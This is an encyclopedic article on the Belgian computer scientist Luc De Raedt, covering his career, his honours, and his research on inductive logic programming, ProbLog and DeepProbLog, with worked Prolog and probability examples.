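# Luc De Raedt: career, research and public views on AI

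## Education, university posts and honours

Luc De Raedt is a Belgian computer scientist who works on combining machine learning with logical reasoning. He is a full professor at KU Leuven in Belgium and directs its artificial intelligence institute, Leuven.AI. Since 2020 he has also been a part-time guest professor at Örebro University in Sweden. According to *Luc De Raedt*, a profile by the Swedish research network ELLIIT, he is known mainly for his work on probabilistic and inductive programming. Probabilistic programming lets programs work with uncertain facts, and inductive programming lets computers find programs from examples.

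Throughout his career, he has studied how a machine can both learn from data and reason. When he took up the Swedish post, he used a self-driving car to explain the difference between learning and reasoning, as Örebro University's *New visiting professor* reports. The car has to learn what pedestrians look like and where they usually walk. It also has to reason about who has the right of way, which it can't work out from photographs of pedestrians alone.

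AI researchers have mostly pursued reasoning and learning separately, but De Raedt has tried to join them. He summed up these attempts in WASP's *Meet Luc De Raedt* (2023), a portrait by the Swedish research programme that funds his guest professorship. He began by using logic for machine learning, later added probability, and now aims to unify both with neural networks. His reason is that a system without reasoning cannot justify its results, and a system without learning cannot adapt to experience. A system that lacks these abilities, he said, cannot "really be called intelligent". An engineer who only needs good predictions could ignore this view of what "intelligent" should mean, but the point about justification is harder to dismiss when someone must answer for a system's decisions.

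### Predicates, clauses and logic programs

The form of logic that De Raedt started from, and still uses, is the logic program. A small family is enough to show how one works:

```
father(karel, jan).
father(jan, els).
parent(els, tom).
parent(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
grandfather(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

`father`, `parent` and `grandfather` are predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of particular objects. The top three lines are facts: Karel is the father of Jan, Jan is the father of Els, and Els is a parent of Tom. The other two lines are clauses, which are if-then rules over predicates. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and capital letters are variables that can stand for anybody. So the last line means that X is a grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The facts and clauses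 together make up a logic program. This one is written in Prolog, the best-known language for logic programs.

A user runs the program by asking a question, such as `grandfather(W, tom)`, which means "Who is a grandfather of Tom?" The computer then searches for a proof.

1. The last clause tells it to find a W who is the father of some Z, where Z is a parent of Tom.
2. It tries the top fact, so W is Karel and Z is Jan. Now it needs `parent(jan, tom)`. No fact matches, and the clause for `parent` only turns the problem into `father(jan, tom)`, which matches no fact either. This attempt fails.
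3. It goes back and tries the next fact, so W is Jan and Z is Els. Now it needs `parent(els, tom)`, and that is a fact. The answer is Jan.

The computer derived the fact that Jan is Tom's grandfather, and the successful steps show why it is true. But a person had to write the grandfather rule. Suppose instead that the computer has only the other four lines, plus a list of pairs who are grandfather and grandchild and a list of pairs who are not. Working out the missing rule from these is a learning problem whose answer is a piece of logic. De Raedt built his early career on problems of this kind.

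### Leuven and Freiburg

De Raedt trained at KU Leuven, and he came to combine logic and machine learning partly by circumstance. "I was in a logic group, but I wanted to do machine learning", he says in Demers's *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (2025). He had already done his Master's on learning, so combining the two seemed natural. In 1989 he made his first visit to the United States, for his first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Detroit, one of the field's main meetings.

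He received his doctorate in computer science in 1991. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online register of doctorates and their supervisors, lists Maurice Bruynooghe as his supervisor and *Interactive Concept-Learning* as his thesis. De Raedt told Demers that the subject "really started to take off" just as he finished.

ELLIIT's profile lists nothing between De Raedt's doctorate and a chair in Germany eight years later, but other records partly fill the gap. He chaired the European Conference on Machine Learning (ECML) in 1994, three years after his PhD, and organised a 1995 meeting on inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of machine learning used to find rules like the missing grandfather clause. He was still in Leuven in early 1998, when Van Laer's *Inductive Classification Logic* (1998), a contact page last revised that February, listed his address at the university's computer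 science department without a job title.

In 1999 he moved to the Albert Ludwig University of Freiburg as full professor and chair of machine learning, at grade C4, then the highest for a German professor. By August, in a data-mining newsletter notice titled *Albert Ludwig U. Freiburg, Germany*, De Raedt (1999) was offering a postdoctoral post of two three-year terms at a "new Lab for Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing". The lab would concentrate on machine learning and data mining, especially inductive logic programming, with applications to bioinformatics and human language. He wanted candidates interested in both fundamental and applied research.

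Kristian Kersting has gone furthest of De Raedt's doctoral students from those years. He took his first degree at Freiburg and worked on his doctorate there from 2000 to 2006, supervised by De Raedt with guidance from the roboticist Wolfram Burgard. His thesis extended inductive logic programming to clauses that carry probabilities, and it won the 2006 dissertation award of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), then called ECCAI. Kersting is now full professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt. He is also founding co-director of hessian.AI, the AI centre of the German state of Hesse, and heads a department at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. He and De Raedt co-edited a book on probabilistic inductive logic programming in 2008. In 2016, with two co-authors, they published a textbook on statistical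 relational AI, which joins logic and probability.

The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists two more of De Raedt's students, Jan Ramon (2002) and José Oramas Mogrovejo (2015), both at KU Leuven. Ramon's date falls in the middle of De Raedt's Freiburg years, which suggests that De Raedt continued to supervise in Leuven during that time. The register relies on submissions and is far from complete. For example, it omits Pedro Zuidberg Dos Martires, who took his doctorate under De Raedt at KU Leuven and stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher. According to his personal site, Zuidberg Dos Martires is now at Örebro University, where he works on systems that learn and reason from raw sensor data.

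De Raedt returned to KU Leuven on 1 October 2006, according to *Luc De Raedt*, his entry in researchportal.be, the register of Flemish research. He joined the Informatics Section of the computer science department. The register lists him in the Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence division from August 2020. In a declarative language, the programmer states what is true and the computer works out the steps, as in the family program above. The register lists 98 projects and 312 publications under his name.

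### The guest professorship at Örebro

De Raedt first visited Örebro in 2014 to give a lecture, and then worked with researchers there on an EU-funded project. The university made him a visiting professor from 1 January 2020. (Örebro University's announcement gives only the day and month. The year comes from Harradine's *Luc de Raedt* (February 2020), a shorter version of the announcement.) He agreed to spend 20 per cent of his time in Örebro and kept his chair in Leuven.

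The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) funds De Raedt's guest professorship. WASP began in 2015 and will run until at least 2031. It has a budget of 6.5 billion Swedish kronor, including 5.1 billion from a private donor, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, according to Linköping University (2024), which hosts the programme. WASP aims partly to bring researchers to Sweden from abroad, and Wallenberg guest professors get the resources to build a research group. Hansson's *Leading AI researcher to Umeå University* (2019) describes a similar appointment from the same months, in which the Italian computer scientist Diego Calvanese joined Umeå University part-time for five years with what he called "very generous funding" for a new research group. De Raedt has held his post for more than five years, and was still a Wallenberg guest professor in September 2025, when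 WASP (2025) reported on a talk he gave in Montreal.

His group at Örebro University works on integrating machine learning and machine reasoning, and is part of the university's Centre for Applied Autonomous Sensor Systems. In an early recruitment notice, the university sought doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to develop two ways of integrating learning and reasoning, one combining logic with probability and the other combining logic with neural networks, and to apply both to autonomous sensor systems. In another early notice, it advertised a lectureship of four to six years in the group, with funding for two further doctoral students.

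Sensor systems are relevant because a robot's stream of measurements has to be connected to the named objects that a logic program needs. De Raedt gave the example of a driverless warehouse truck, used for moving pallets, that loses sight of a second truck when a column comes between them. Its software has to represent the other truck as still existing and able to come out again, which small children learn about hidden objects from games like peekaboo. A system that uses only the current camera image can't reason about the hidden truck. De Raedt said Örebro had "always been strong" at the earlier step of assigning a symbol to an object, so that pedestrians of every shape and size count as pedestrians.

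The plan led to published work. De Raedt's Örebro University staff page, *Luc De Raedt*, lists a 2020 paper on learning and reasoning with noisy data for "probabilistic anchoring". Anchoring means linking symbols to the objects that sensors detect. Zuidberg Dos Martires was the paper's first author, and Amy Loutfi, the Örebro professor who had welcomed De Raedt's appointment, was a co-author. A 2024 paper returned to the subject of hidden things, testing how well systems answer questions about partly visible scenes.

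The University of Antwerp gave De Raedt its Francqui Chair for 2019–2020, through which a Belgian foundation invites scholars to give a series of guest lectures at another university. The organisers postponed his inaugural lecture, due on 12 March 2020, because of the coronavirus. The course went ahead online in April and May, as the University of Antwerp's *Francqui Chair Luc De Raedt* records. It covered probability and logic, then their combination, and ended with neural networks. According to the course description, "integrated approaches are needed for genuine artificial intelligence", a position he repeated to WASP three years later.

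### Fellowships and the 2026 service award

De Raedt is a fellow of three scientific bodies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected him in 2019 for bringing logical and relational representations into machine learning and probabilistic models. AAAI fellows have made significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. It elected Kersting in 2024 for work on statistical relational AI and neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

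The EurAI fellowship is the European counterpart. EurAI created it in 1999 and limits it to 3 per cent of the membership of its member societies, according to King's College London's *Michael Elected EurAI Fellow* (2020). *EurAI honors*, a page of the Benelux AI association BNVKI, lists De Raedt and his former supervisor Bruynooghe as fellows, without years of election. His third fellowship is from ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of machine learning researchers. ELLIS's *Luc De Raedt* gives no date, but in January 2021 KU Leuven's *News* reported that he had joined a new ELLIS fellows programme on semantic, symbolic and interpretable machine learning, with members from 14 European institutions. Kersting is one of the programme's directors. De Raedt has also won two ERC Advanced Grants, large five-year awards from the European Research Council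 to established researchers, in 2015 and 2023.

In 2026 EurAI gave De Raedt its Distinguished Service Award, which dates from 2012 and honours work for the research community. AIhub's *Congratulations to the 2026 EurAI distinguished service award winners* (2026) reports that the other 2026 recipient was Jérôme Lang, honoured for helping to establish computational social choice, the study of how groups can combine their preferences. EurAI's *Distinguished Service Award 2026* credits De Raedt with, among other things, "unifying research communities" and cites two mergers as evidence.

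The Dutch AI association, founded by 19 researchers in 1981, later merged with its Belgian counterpart and took the name BNVKI. In 2008 it admitted Luxembourg and became the Benelux Association for Artificial Intelligence. Sources disagree about the date of the merger. EurAI's *Benelux Association for Artificial Intelligence (BNVKI)* gives 1998, while the Belgian trade publication Computable gives 1987. The later year fits De Raedt's career much better. In 1987 he was four years short of his doctorate, so he is unlikely to have been "a driving force" behind a merger of two national associations. From 1996 to 1998, by contrast, he sat on the board of ECCAI, the European body to which such associations belong.

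De Raedt's part in the other merger was more specific. Europe had one conference for machine learning, ECML, and another for finding patterns in large databases, PKDD (Principles and Practice of Knowledge Discovery in Databases), though the two subjects overlap heavily. According to EurAI's award citation, De Raedt started the practice of regularly holding the two together, and they eventually became a single conference, ECML/PKDD. Award citations tend to be generous, and mergers take more than one person, but he did co-chair the 2001 joint conference while he was at Freiburg. He also co-authored a paper at the 2025 edition in Porto.

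De Raedt chaired or co-chaired ECML in 1994, ECML/PKDD in 2001, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2005, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 2012 and IJCAI in 2022. He was a founding member of the International Machine Learning Society and a trustee of IJCAI, and he has coordinated several European Union projects that brought together researchers in machine learning, databases and constraint solving. In 2026 he organised ESSAI, the European summer school on AI.

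At conferences like these, the programme chair is responsible for choosing the papers and has to turn thousands of reviewers' scores from different specialities into one programme. De Raedt told Demers that keeping acceptance rates balanced between areas was one of the real challenges. When he prepared ICML 2005, he saw that some subfields had accepted 65 to 70 per cent of their papers the year before, and others far fewer. He thought this was because reviewers in newer subfields were less strict than those in established ones.

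He faced the same difficulty at IJCAI 2022, one of the first large AI conferences held in person again after the pandemic. Some communities treat IJCAI as their main conference of the year and send it their best work, while others send theirs to bigger specialised meetings, so the quality of submissions varies by field. De Raedt also found computer vision reviewers fairly lenient and machine learning reviewers stricter.

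If reviewers in one field give an average of five out of ten and reviewers in another give six, a single cut-off at six excludes the typical paper from the first field and admits the typical paper from the second, even if the two are equally good. De Raedt's answer was to compare average review scores across fields and monitor them closely, an approach he called scientific. A chair can see from the averages that two fields differ, but someone has to read the papers to tell whether the higher-scoring field had more lenient reviewers or better papers.

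## Learning logical rules from examples

In the late 1980s, when De Raedt was a doctoral student, standard machine learning programs learned from a single table. Each row described one example, and each column held one attribute, such as size or colour. The programs looked for rules that predicted one column, the class, from the others. Inductive logic programming developed in response to the limits of this approach. In their survey of the field, *Inductive Logic Programming*, Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) named two of these limits. Many kinds of knowledge do not fit in a single table, and the programs had difficulty using background knowledge, the facts and rules a learner has before it sees the examples.

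Van Laer and De Raedt (2000), in *How to Upgrade Propositional Learners to First Order Logic*, show why some examples are hard to represent in a table. If every example is a picture with one shape on the left and one on the right, six columns are enough to record the shape, size and colour of each. If a picture can contain any number of shapes, someone has to fix a maximum and leave many cells empty. They also have to number the shapes, which have no natural order. There are 120 ways to number five shapes, and each can give a different row for the same picture. Relations add even more columns, because "inside" alone needs 20 for five shapes, one for each ordered pair. Molecules cause the same problems because they differ in their number of atoms and bonds. In logic, a picture is a list of facts, such as `inside(o2, o1)`, which can be any length.

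### CLINT

In *Towards Friendly Concept-Learners* (1989), De Raedt and Bruynooghe presented CLINT ("Concept-Learning in an INTeractive way"), a program that learns the definition of a predicate by asking a user questions. They used "friendly" to mean that the user has to supply at most one positive example for each clause, and only has to name the objects in that example. CLINT identifies which relations between the objects might be relevant and generates most of the other examples itself.

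Their paper includes a session in which a user teaches CLINT the predicate `same_color`. The program already has facts about tables, blocks and other objects, including their colours and weights.

1. The user types `same_color(t2, b4)`, meaning that table t2 and block b4 have the same colour.
2. CLINT collects every relation that holds for t2 and b4 and that its simplest rule language allows. That language can mention only the two objects themselves, so all CLINT finds is that t2 is a table, b4 is a block, and both are objects.
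3. It replaces the names with variables to get a starting clause, the most specific rule available: `same_color(X, Y) :- table(X), block(Y), object(X), object(Y).`
4. It looks for a small set of conditions to drop so that the rule accepts a new pair, picks such a pair at random, and asks the user about it. Do t1 and t1 have the same colour? The user says yes, and CLINT drops `block(Y)`. Do b1 and t1? Yes again, and `table(X)` goes too.

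The rule is now `same_color(X, Y) :- object(X), object(Y).` This means that any two objects have the same colour. CLINT's two questions didn't expose the mistake, because one compared a table with itself and the other happened to compare two objects of the same colour. CLINT therefore adds the rule to its knowledge, and the user has to correct it.

5. The user reports that t2 and b5 do not have the same colour. CLINT retraces its proof that they do, and checks with the user that b5 and t2 really are objects. They are, so the clause must be at fault, and CLINT retracts it.
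6. The original example now needs a new explanation. The old starting clause won't do, because b5 is a block as well. CLINT moves to a richer language, in which a condition can introduce a new value, and adds the weight, composition and colour of each object. This still fails to exclude t2 and b5, which have weights and colours too.
7. The next language allows comparisons between these values. CLINT adds two that hold for t2 and b4: their colours are equal (`CX = CY`), and t2 weighs less than b4. The new starting clause no longer accepts t2 and b5.
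8. CLINT starts dropping conditions again. The weight comparison goes when the user confirms that b1 has the same colour as b1, since nothing weighs less than itself. The colour comparison stays, because the user says no to b1 and b2.

After removing some redundant conditions, CLINT arrives at the right rule:

```
same_color(X, Y) :- color(X, CX), color(Y, CY), CX = CY.
```

The CLINT session took about 50 seconds of processor time on a SUN 3/50 workstation. The user typed two examples and answered nine yes-or-no questions. A Prolog programmer could have written the rule in less time, but the user only needed to recognise whether two things matched.

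De Raedt and Bruynooghe proved that CLINT eventually reaches a correct definition if its languages and existing predicates can express one. They also listed its weaknesses. Retracting a clause can disrupt other predicates that CLINT learned with its help, so users should teach easy predicates first and test them well. If the background knowledge lacks the relevant predicates, CLINT needs more clauses or more complicated ones. It does not always find the shortest definition. If no clause can separate some positive example from some negative one, it never stops moving to richer languages. In a later paper on similar systems, Esposito and colleagues noted that CLINT relies strongly on its user to keep the search small, which makes it unsuitable for large datasets when nobody can answer its questions.

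The work on CLINT led to De Raedt's 1991 thesis. *Interactive Concept-Learning and Constructive Induction by Analogy* (De Raedt and Bruynooghe, 1992), a 44-page article in the journal *Machine Learning*, described an extended version of the system. De Raedt's book *Interactive theory revision: an inductive logic programming approach* (Academic Press, 1992) emphasized correction. Theory revision starts with an imperfect set of clauses and repairs it with as few changes as possible, much as CLINT does after a user reports an error. Inductive logic programming, the field named in the subtitle, had only just received its name.

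### A definition of the learning problem

Stephen Muggleton, then at Oxford, and De Raedt set out what the systems in this new field had in common. In their definition, a learner receives background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It has to find a hypothesis H, which is a set of clauses. Their first example is about a family in which the learner knows what a grandfather is but has no rule for "parent". This is B:

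```
mother(jane, john).
mother(jane, alice).
father(henry, jane).
grandfather(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

The positive examples are that Henry is the grandfather of John and of Alice. The negative examples are that John is not Henry's grandfather and Alice is not John's. The hypothesis is that mothers are parents: `parent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).`

H must meet four conditions. Here ∧ means "and", ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "does not imply", and □ is a contradiction. E⁻ stands for the statements that the negative examples are false.

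| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prior satisfiability | B ∧ E⁻ ⊭ □ | The background knowledge does not contradict the negative examples. |
| Prior necessity | B ⊭ E⁺ | The background knowledge does not imply the positive examples by itself, so there is something to learn. |
| Posterior sufficiency | B ∧ H ⊨ E⁺ | The background knowledge and the hypothesis together imply all the positive examples. |
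| Posterior satisfiability | B ∧ H ∧ E⁻ ⊭ □ | The background knowledge and the hypothesis together do not contradict the negative examples. |

In the family example, B doesn't specify who is a parent, so it implies no grandfather relations. This satisfies both "prior" conditions. With H added, Jane is a parent of John and Alice, so Henry is the grandfather of both, which satisfies posterior sufficiency. No other grandfather relations follow, so H contradicts neither negative example.

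However, H also passes if it says that everybody is a parent of everybody, which is a much worse hypothesis. Henry is then the grandfather of John and Alice, but also of Jane and of himself, and neither negative example rules this out. Muggleton and De Raedt mention evidence that would, namely that nobody is their own grandfather. They also give the example of a creature called Tweety, which has wings and a beak. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a vulture" both explain this observation, but a sensible ornithologist would not yet guess that Tweety is a vulture. A learner therefore needs to rank the hypotheses that meet the conditions, and Muggleton and De Raedt propose ranking them by their probability given B and the evidence. In practice, learners also restrict the form that rules can take, as CLINT's languages do.

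The learner then has to search a very large space of possible rules. It can skip much of this space by ordering hypotheses from general to specific, where G is more general than S if G logically entails S (G ⊨ S). If a hypothesis fails to explain a positive example, every more specific one fails too, and if it contradicts a negative example, so does every more general one. Most ILP systems compare clauses by θ-subsumption, under which clause C₁ is more general than clause C₂ if some substitution θ for the variables in C₁ turns every part of C₁ into a part of C₂ (C₁θ ⊆ C₂). For instance, "X is the father of Y if X is a parent of Y and X is male" is more general than "Jef is the father of Wim if Jef is a parent of Wim, Jef is male and Ann is female", with Jef substituted for X and Wim for Y. CLINT searches from specific to general, while other systems, such as Ross Quinlan's FOIL, start from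 the most general rule and add conditions.

All this belongs to what Muggleton and De Raedt call the normal setting, in which a hypothesis may go beyond the data. They contrast it with a "nonmonotonic" setting, in which a learner accepts only rules that already hold in the data. Suppose that Tweety and Oliver are birds, and the data show that Tweety flies but not whether Oliver does. In the normal setting, a learner may conclude that all birds fly, and so predict that Oliver flies. In the nonmonotonic setting, whatever the data do not imply counts as false, so Oliver is a bird that doesn't fly and the learner rejects the rule.

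The nonmonotonic setting is the more cautious of the two, and it serves a different purpose, which is to describe regularities in a database. From a database in which Luc is male, Lieve is female and both are human, a learner can derive that every human is male or female and that nobody is both. A programmer could use such rules to check new entries. But the rules don't always predict anything, and the database has to be complete about each individual. In a medical database, for example, a symptom that wasn't recorded would count as absent.

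### The European project and its uses in biology

Researchers in Leuven coordinated a project on inductive logic programming (ILP), number 6020 in ESPRIT, the European programme for information technology research. The project aimed to extend table-based learning methods to logic programming, and it helped to fund the 1994 survey. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, groups the results under five topics: revising theories, inventing new predicates, handling imperfect data, describing which rules a learner may consider, and the theory of what such systems can learn. Some of the theoretical results showed that no efficient method can reliably learn certain classes of logic program. The partners also used ILP in software engineering, such as for generating test cases for programs.

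According to the project summary, the partners met and exceeded their objectives, but this is weak evidence because project summaries usually report success. The biological work at Oxford is better evidence. According to CORDIS, the Oxford group published in respected biology journals, used a general-purpose ILP system called Golem, and produced rules that biologists found understandable.

Muggleton and De Raedt describe two biological problems on which researchers used Golem. In drug design, Golem used compounds of known medical activity to find rules that predicted the activity of untried ones. These rules were more accurate than traditional statistical methods, and chemists could read them for hints about what to make next. Researchers also used Golem to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. On a restricted version of this problem, biological background knowledge and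 the ability to describe structure raised accuracy on an independent test set from about 70 to about 80 per cent. Published methods of the time scored between 50 and 60 per cent on the general problem.

### Decision trees with variables

In the later 1990s De Raedt's group in Leuven took a different approach and adapted successful table-based methods to logic. The best-known case is Tilde, which Hendrik Blockeel and De Raedt published in 1998. It learns decision trees, in which each node tests an example and the result leads to another test or to a class. Such trees were already very popular, but Blockeel noted in his dissertation that few systems could learn them from relational data.

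Blockeel, De Raedt and colleagues (2000), in *Scaling Up Inductive Logic Programming by Learning From Interpretations*, explain Tilde with pictures of shapes that belong to a positive or a negative class. Each picture is a small set of facts. One contains a circle o1 and, inside it, an upward-pointing triangle o2. Tilde finds this tree:

```
Is there a triangle X?
    no:  negative
    yes: Is that same X inside some Y?
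             yes: positive
             no:  negative
```

Unlike in an ordinary decision tree, the two questions share the variable X. If the lower question were only whether something is inside something else, a picture with a square in a circle and a triangle off to one side would wrongly count as positive. X cannot appear in the top question's "no" branch, because the pictures there contain no triangle for it to refer to.

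Tilde builds the tree from the top. At the first node it can test only whether the picture contains a triangle, a square or a circle, because its other tests need an object to refer to. It tries all three on the examples and keeps the one that best separates the classes. In the "yes" branch, tests can refer to the triangle, X, and there are now ten candidates, such as whether X points up, whether X is inside something, and whether there is also a circle. Tilde repeats this until no further test helps.

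Researchers often tested ILP systems on a set of 188 molecules, of which 125 cause genetic mutations and 63 do not. Van Laer and De Raedt reproduce the accuracy, in per cent, of Tilde, FOIL and Muggleton's later system Progol, with increasing amounts of background knowledge:

| Background knowledge | FOIL | Progol | Tilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms and bonds | 61 | 76 | 75 |
| Also the charges of atoms | 61 | 81 | 79 |
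| Also two measurements of the whole molecule | 83 | 83 | 85 |
| Also larger structures, such as rings | 82 | 88 | 86 |

Guessing "causes mutations" every time would score 66 per cent, and FOIL scored below that until it had the measurements. Tilde and Progol performed about equally well, since two percentage points is only about four molecules. Extra background knowledge made a much larger difference than the choice between these two systems. It raised Tilde's score by 11 points, which supports the original complaint about learners that could make little use of such knowledge.

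### Noise, search costs and program synthesis

The four conditions of the 1994 definition do not allow for errors in the data. If somebody mistakenly lists Alice as John's grandfather among the positive examples, the correct rule for "parent" no longer explains all of them, and the learner has to reject it or add something false. Real data contain many such errors. The ESPRIT partners adapted ways of tolerating them from table-based learning. Tilde likewise prunes unreliable branches with a method borrowed from C4.5, an existing decision tree program, and each end point predicts the majority class. De Raedt later turned to probability, which can express uncertainty in the rules themselves.

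Slow search was harder to avoid. As Blockeel and colleagues explain, the space of possible clauses is far larger than the space of rules over a table, and can be infinite. Checking whether a clause covers an example may take a database query or even a proof. In most ILP systems, that check also involves all the other examples, so the running time grows faster than the amount of data. Paes (2011), in a thesis on theory revision, argued that few people used such systems, even though several had been successful, because their search spaces were large.

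Tilde avoids some of this computation by treating each example as a separate small database. One version loads examples from disk one at a time, and Blockeel and colleagues found that its running time grew only in proportion to the number of examples, up to about 100,000. But treating examples separately means giving up recursion, in which a rule refers to itself. To check whether d is in the list [e, d, c, b], a recursive program checks whether d is in the shorter list [d, c, b], which is a different example. Van Laer and De Raedt thought that most real applications could do without recursion, and they knew of only a few recursive rules in practical use. Their view was reasonable for molecules, but giving up recursion excluded many programs that a programmer would want a computer to write.

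Automatic programming had been one of the early hopes for ILP. Golem and FOIL could learn quicksort, a standard recursive method for sorting a list, from as few as six or ten examples, but they needed a lot of help, including ready-made predicates for splitting and joining lists. Muggleton and De Raedt concluded that programming from examples alone "will never be practical", because writing a program by hand is easier than writing out hundreds or thousands of examples. They wanted learners to also accept more general statements about a program, for example that its output must be in order.

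The bibliography dblp lists De Raedt as a co-author of reports on three seminars about inductive programming between 2019 and 2023. By then large language models were learning to write code in a different way. They usually start from a description in words and draw on the huge amount of code in their training data, so the 1994 objection to using examples alone hardly applies to them. But De Raedt's doubts had gone beyond that objection. He told Demers in 2025 that he had become "a bit pessimistic" about program synthesis and had thought it would never work the way researchers were doing it. He said of the language models' success, "I never believed it would happen in my lifetime".

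## Adding probability and neural networks to logic

In an ordinary logic program, a fact is either present or absent, with no way to express how likely it is. If an experiment suggests but doesn't prove that two proteins interact, the programmer has to either include the interaction as certain or leave it out and lose the evidence.

De Raedt took up this problem in Freiburg, where he and his doctoral student Kristian Kersting developed Bayesian logic programs, in which each clause has a table of probabilities. For instance, a clause about inheritance can give a carrier's child a one-in-two chance of having the gene.

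### ProbLog

ProbLog, which De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced in 2007, is simpler. It attaches probabilities to facts and leaves the clauses as they are in Prolog. Its first use was to find links in biological networks, where a researcher may want to know how likely it is that a gene and a disease are connected when every step between them is uncertain. A network with three connections is enough to show the method:

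```
0.8::edge(a, b).
0.5::edge(b, c).
0.3::edge(a, c).
path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Z), path(Z, Y).
```

The top line means that the edge from a to b exists with probability 0.8, independently of the other edges. According to the two clauses, there is a path from X to Y if an edge leads from X directly to Y or to some Z that has a path to Y.

A path from a to c can use the direct edge, which exists with probability 0.3, or the route through b, which needs two edges and so has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance that neither route exists is (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42, so the chance of at least one path is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. Adding the two routes' probabilities would give 0.7, which is too high because it counts twice the case where both routes exist.

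Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, a later paper that De Raedt co-authored, explain the general definition behind this answer. Every choice of which uncertain facts are true makes a "possible world", and the probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds. Three edges make eight worlds, and five of them contain a path from a to c:

| a to b | b to c | a to c | Probability |
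|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| no | no | yes | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03 |

These add up to 0.58.

Multiplying the chances of failure gave the same answer only because the two routes have no edge in common. Manhaeve and colleagues use a standard example where this method fails. A burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm, and Mary calls if she hears it (0.5). The probability that there is a burglary and Mary calls because of it is 0.05, and for an earthquake it is 0.1. If these events were independent, the probability of a call would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. But both depend on whether Mary hears the alarm, so the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14.

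Listing the worlds always works, but 20 uncertain facts already produce more than a million worlds. Current versions of ProbLog use a four-step method that avoids listing them.

1. They collect the facts and clauses on which the query depends.
2. They turn these into a single logical formula. For the path, it is "a–c, or both a–b and b–c".
3. They compile the formula into a form whose alternatives cannot overlap, such as "a–c, or else no a–c but both a–b and b–c".
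4. They replace each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

The compiled formula is called a circuit. Compiling it is often the slowest step, but the same circuit works again when the probabilities change.

### SYNTH, the first ERC Advanced Grant

De Raedt won his first ERC Advanced Grant in the 2015 call, for SYNTH (Synthesising Inductive Data Models), a project that aimed to automate the work of a data scientist. It ran from 1 September 2016 to 28 February 2022, according to researchportal.be. Under the plan published on CORDIS, a user would supply a set of tables, and the system would restructure them, work out what was worth learning from them and build the models. The user could then ask it to predict values, fill gaps or find inconsistencies.

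The final summary, CORDIS's *Synthesising Inductive Data Models*, lists many tools. Several rearranged messy spreadsheets so that learning programs could use them, and one of these combined the language model GPT-3 with Excel's Flash Fill feature. Others learned spreadsheet formulas or constraints from examples. The team treated autocompletion as the overall test, in which the software should predict the remaining cells of a partly filled spreadsheet and estimate how likely its predictions are to be correct. It built a prototype, VisualSynth, that combined several of these functions. The researchers also applied their methods to nurse rostering and robotics. Sports analytics, one of the two application areas in the original plan, does not appear in the summary. The prototype and tools are useful research results, but they fall well short of automating the job.

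The project's best-known result is DeepProbLog, a language that connects neural networks to ProbLog through the neural predicate. According to the summary, it was "most surprising, and unplanned" that the team could connect the two.

### DeepProbLog and the neural predicate

A ProbLog programmer has to supply a probability for each fact or learn it from data. Fixed probabilities don't work for photographs, because every photograph is new. In DeepProbLog, a neural network takes the image as input and outputs the probabilities. The logic program uses them like any others, so ProbLog's definition of a query's probability still applies.

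Manhaeve and colleagues demonstrated this with the addition of handwritten digits. The program receives two images and has to give their sum. It needs only one clause besides the neural predicate `digit`:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
```

Suppose the network reads the first image as a 3 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. It reads the second as a 5 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. A sum of 8 can come from 3 + 5, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or from 8 + 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. These cases cannot both be true, so here their probabilities can be added to get 0.74.

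The training examples contain only pairs of images and their sums, with no labels for the individual digits. The network can still learn because the program can calculate how much each of the network's outputs affects the probability of the correct sum. If that sum is 8, raising the probability that the first image is a 3 by 0.01 raises the probability of the correct sum by 0.008, while doing the same for an 8 raises it by only 0.002. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 3. If the correct sum were 13, only 8 + 5 would fit, and training would push the network towards reading the first image as an 8. Backpropagation, the ordinary method for training neural networks, then adjusts the network's internal settings. The same network reads both images, so it learns from each of them.

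The 2018 paper shows the results for this task only as learning curves. In an extended version, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) give the accuracy in per cent, next to that of an ordinary neural network that had to learn the sums directly:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Neural network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.20 | 93.46 |
| 3,000 | 92.18 | 78.32 |
| 300 | 67.19 | 23.64 |

DeepProbLog had the largest advantage when data were scarce, though with 300 pairs its results varied widely from run to run. It had this advantage because its network only has to tell ten digits apart, while the ordinary network has to learn what to do with 100 combinations of digits. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since only DeepProbLog is given the rule for addition, but the method is designed to use such knowledge and helps only where somebody can write the rule down.

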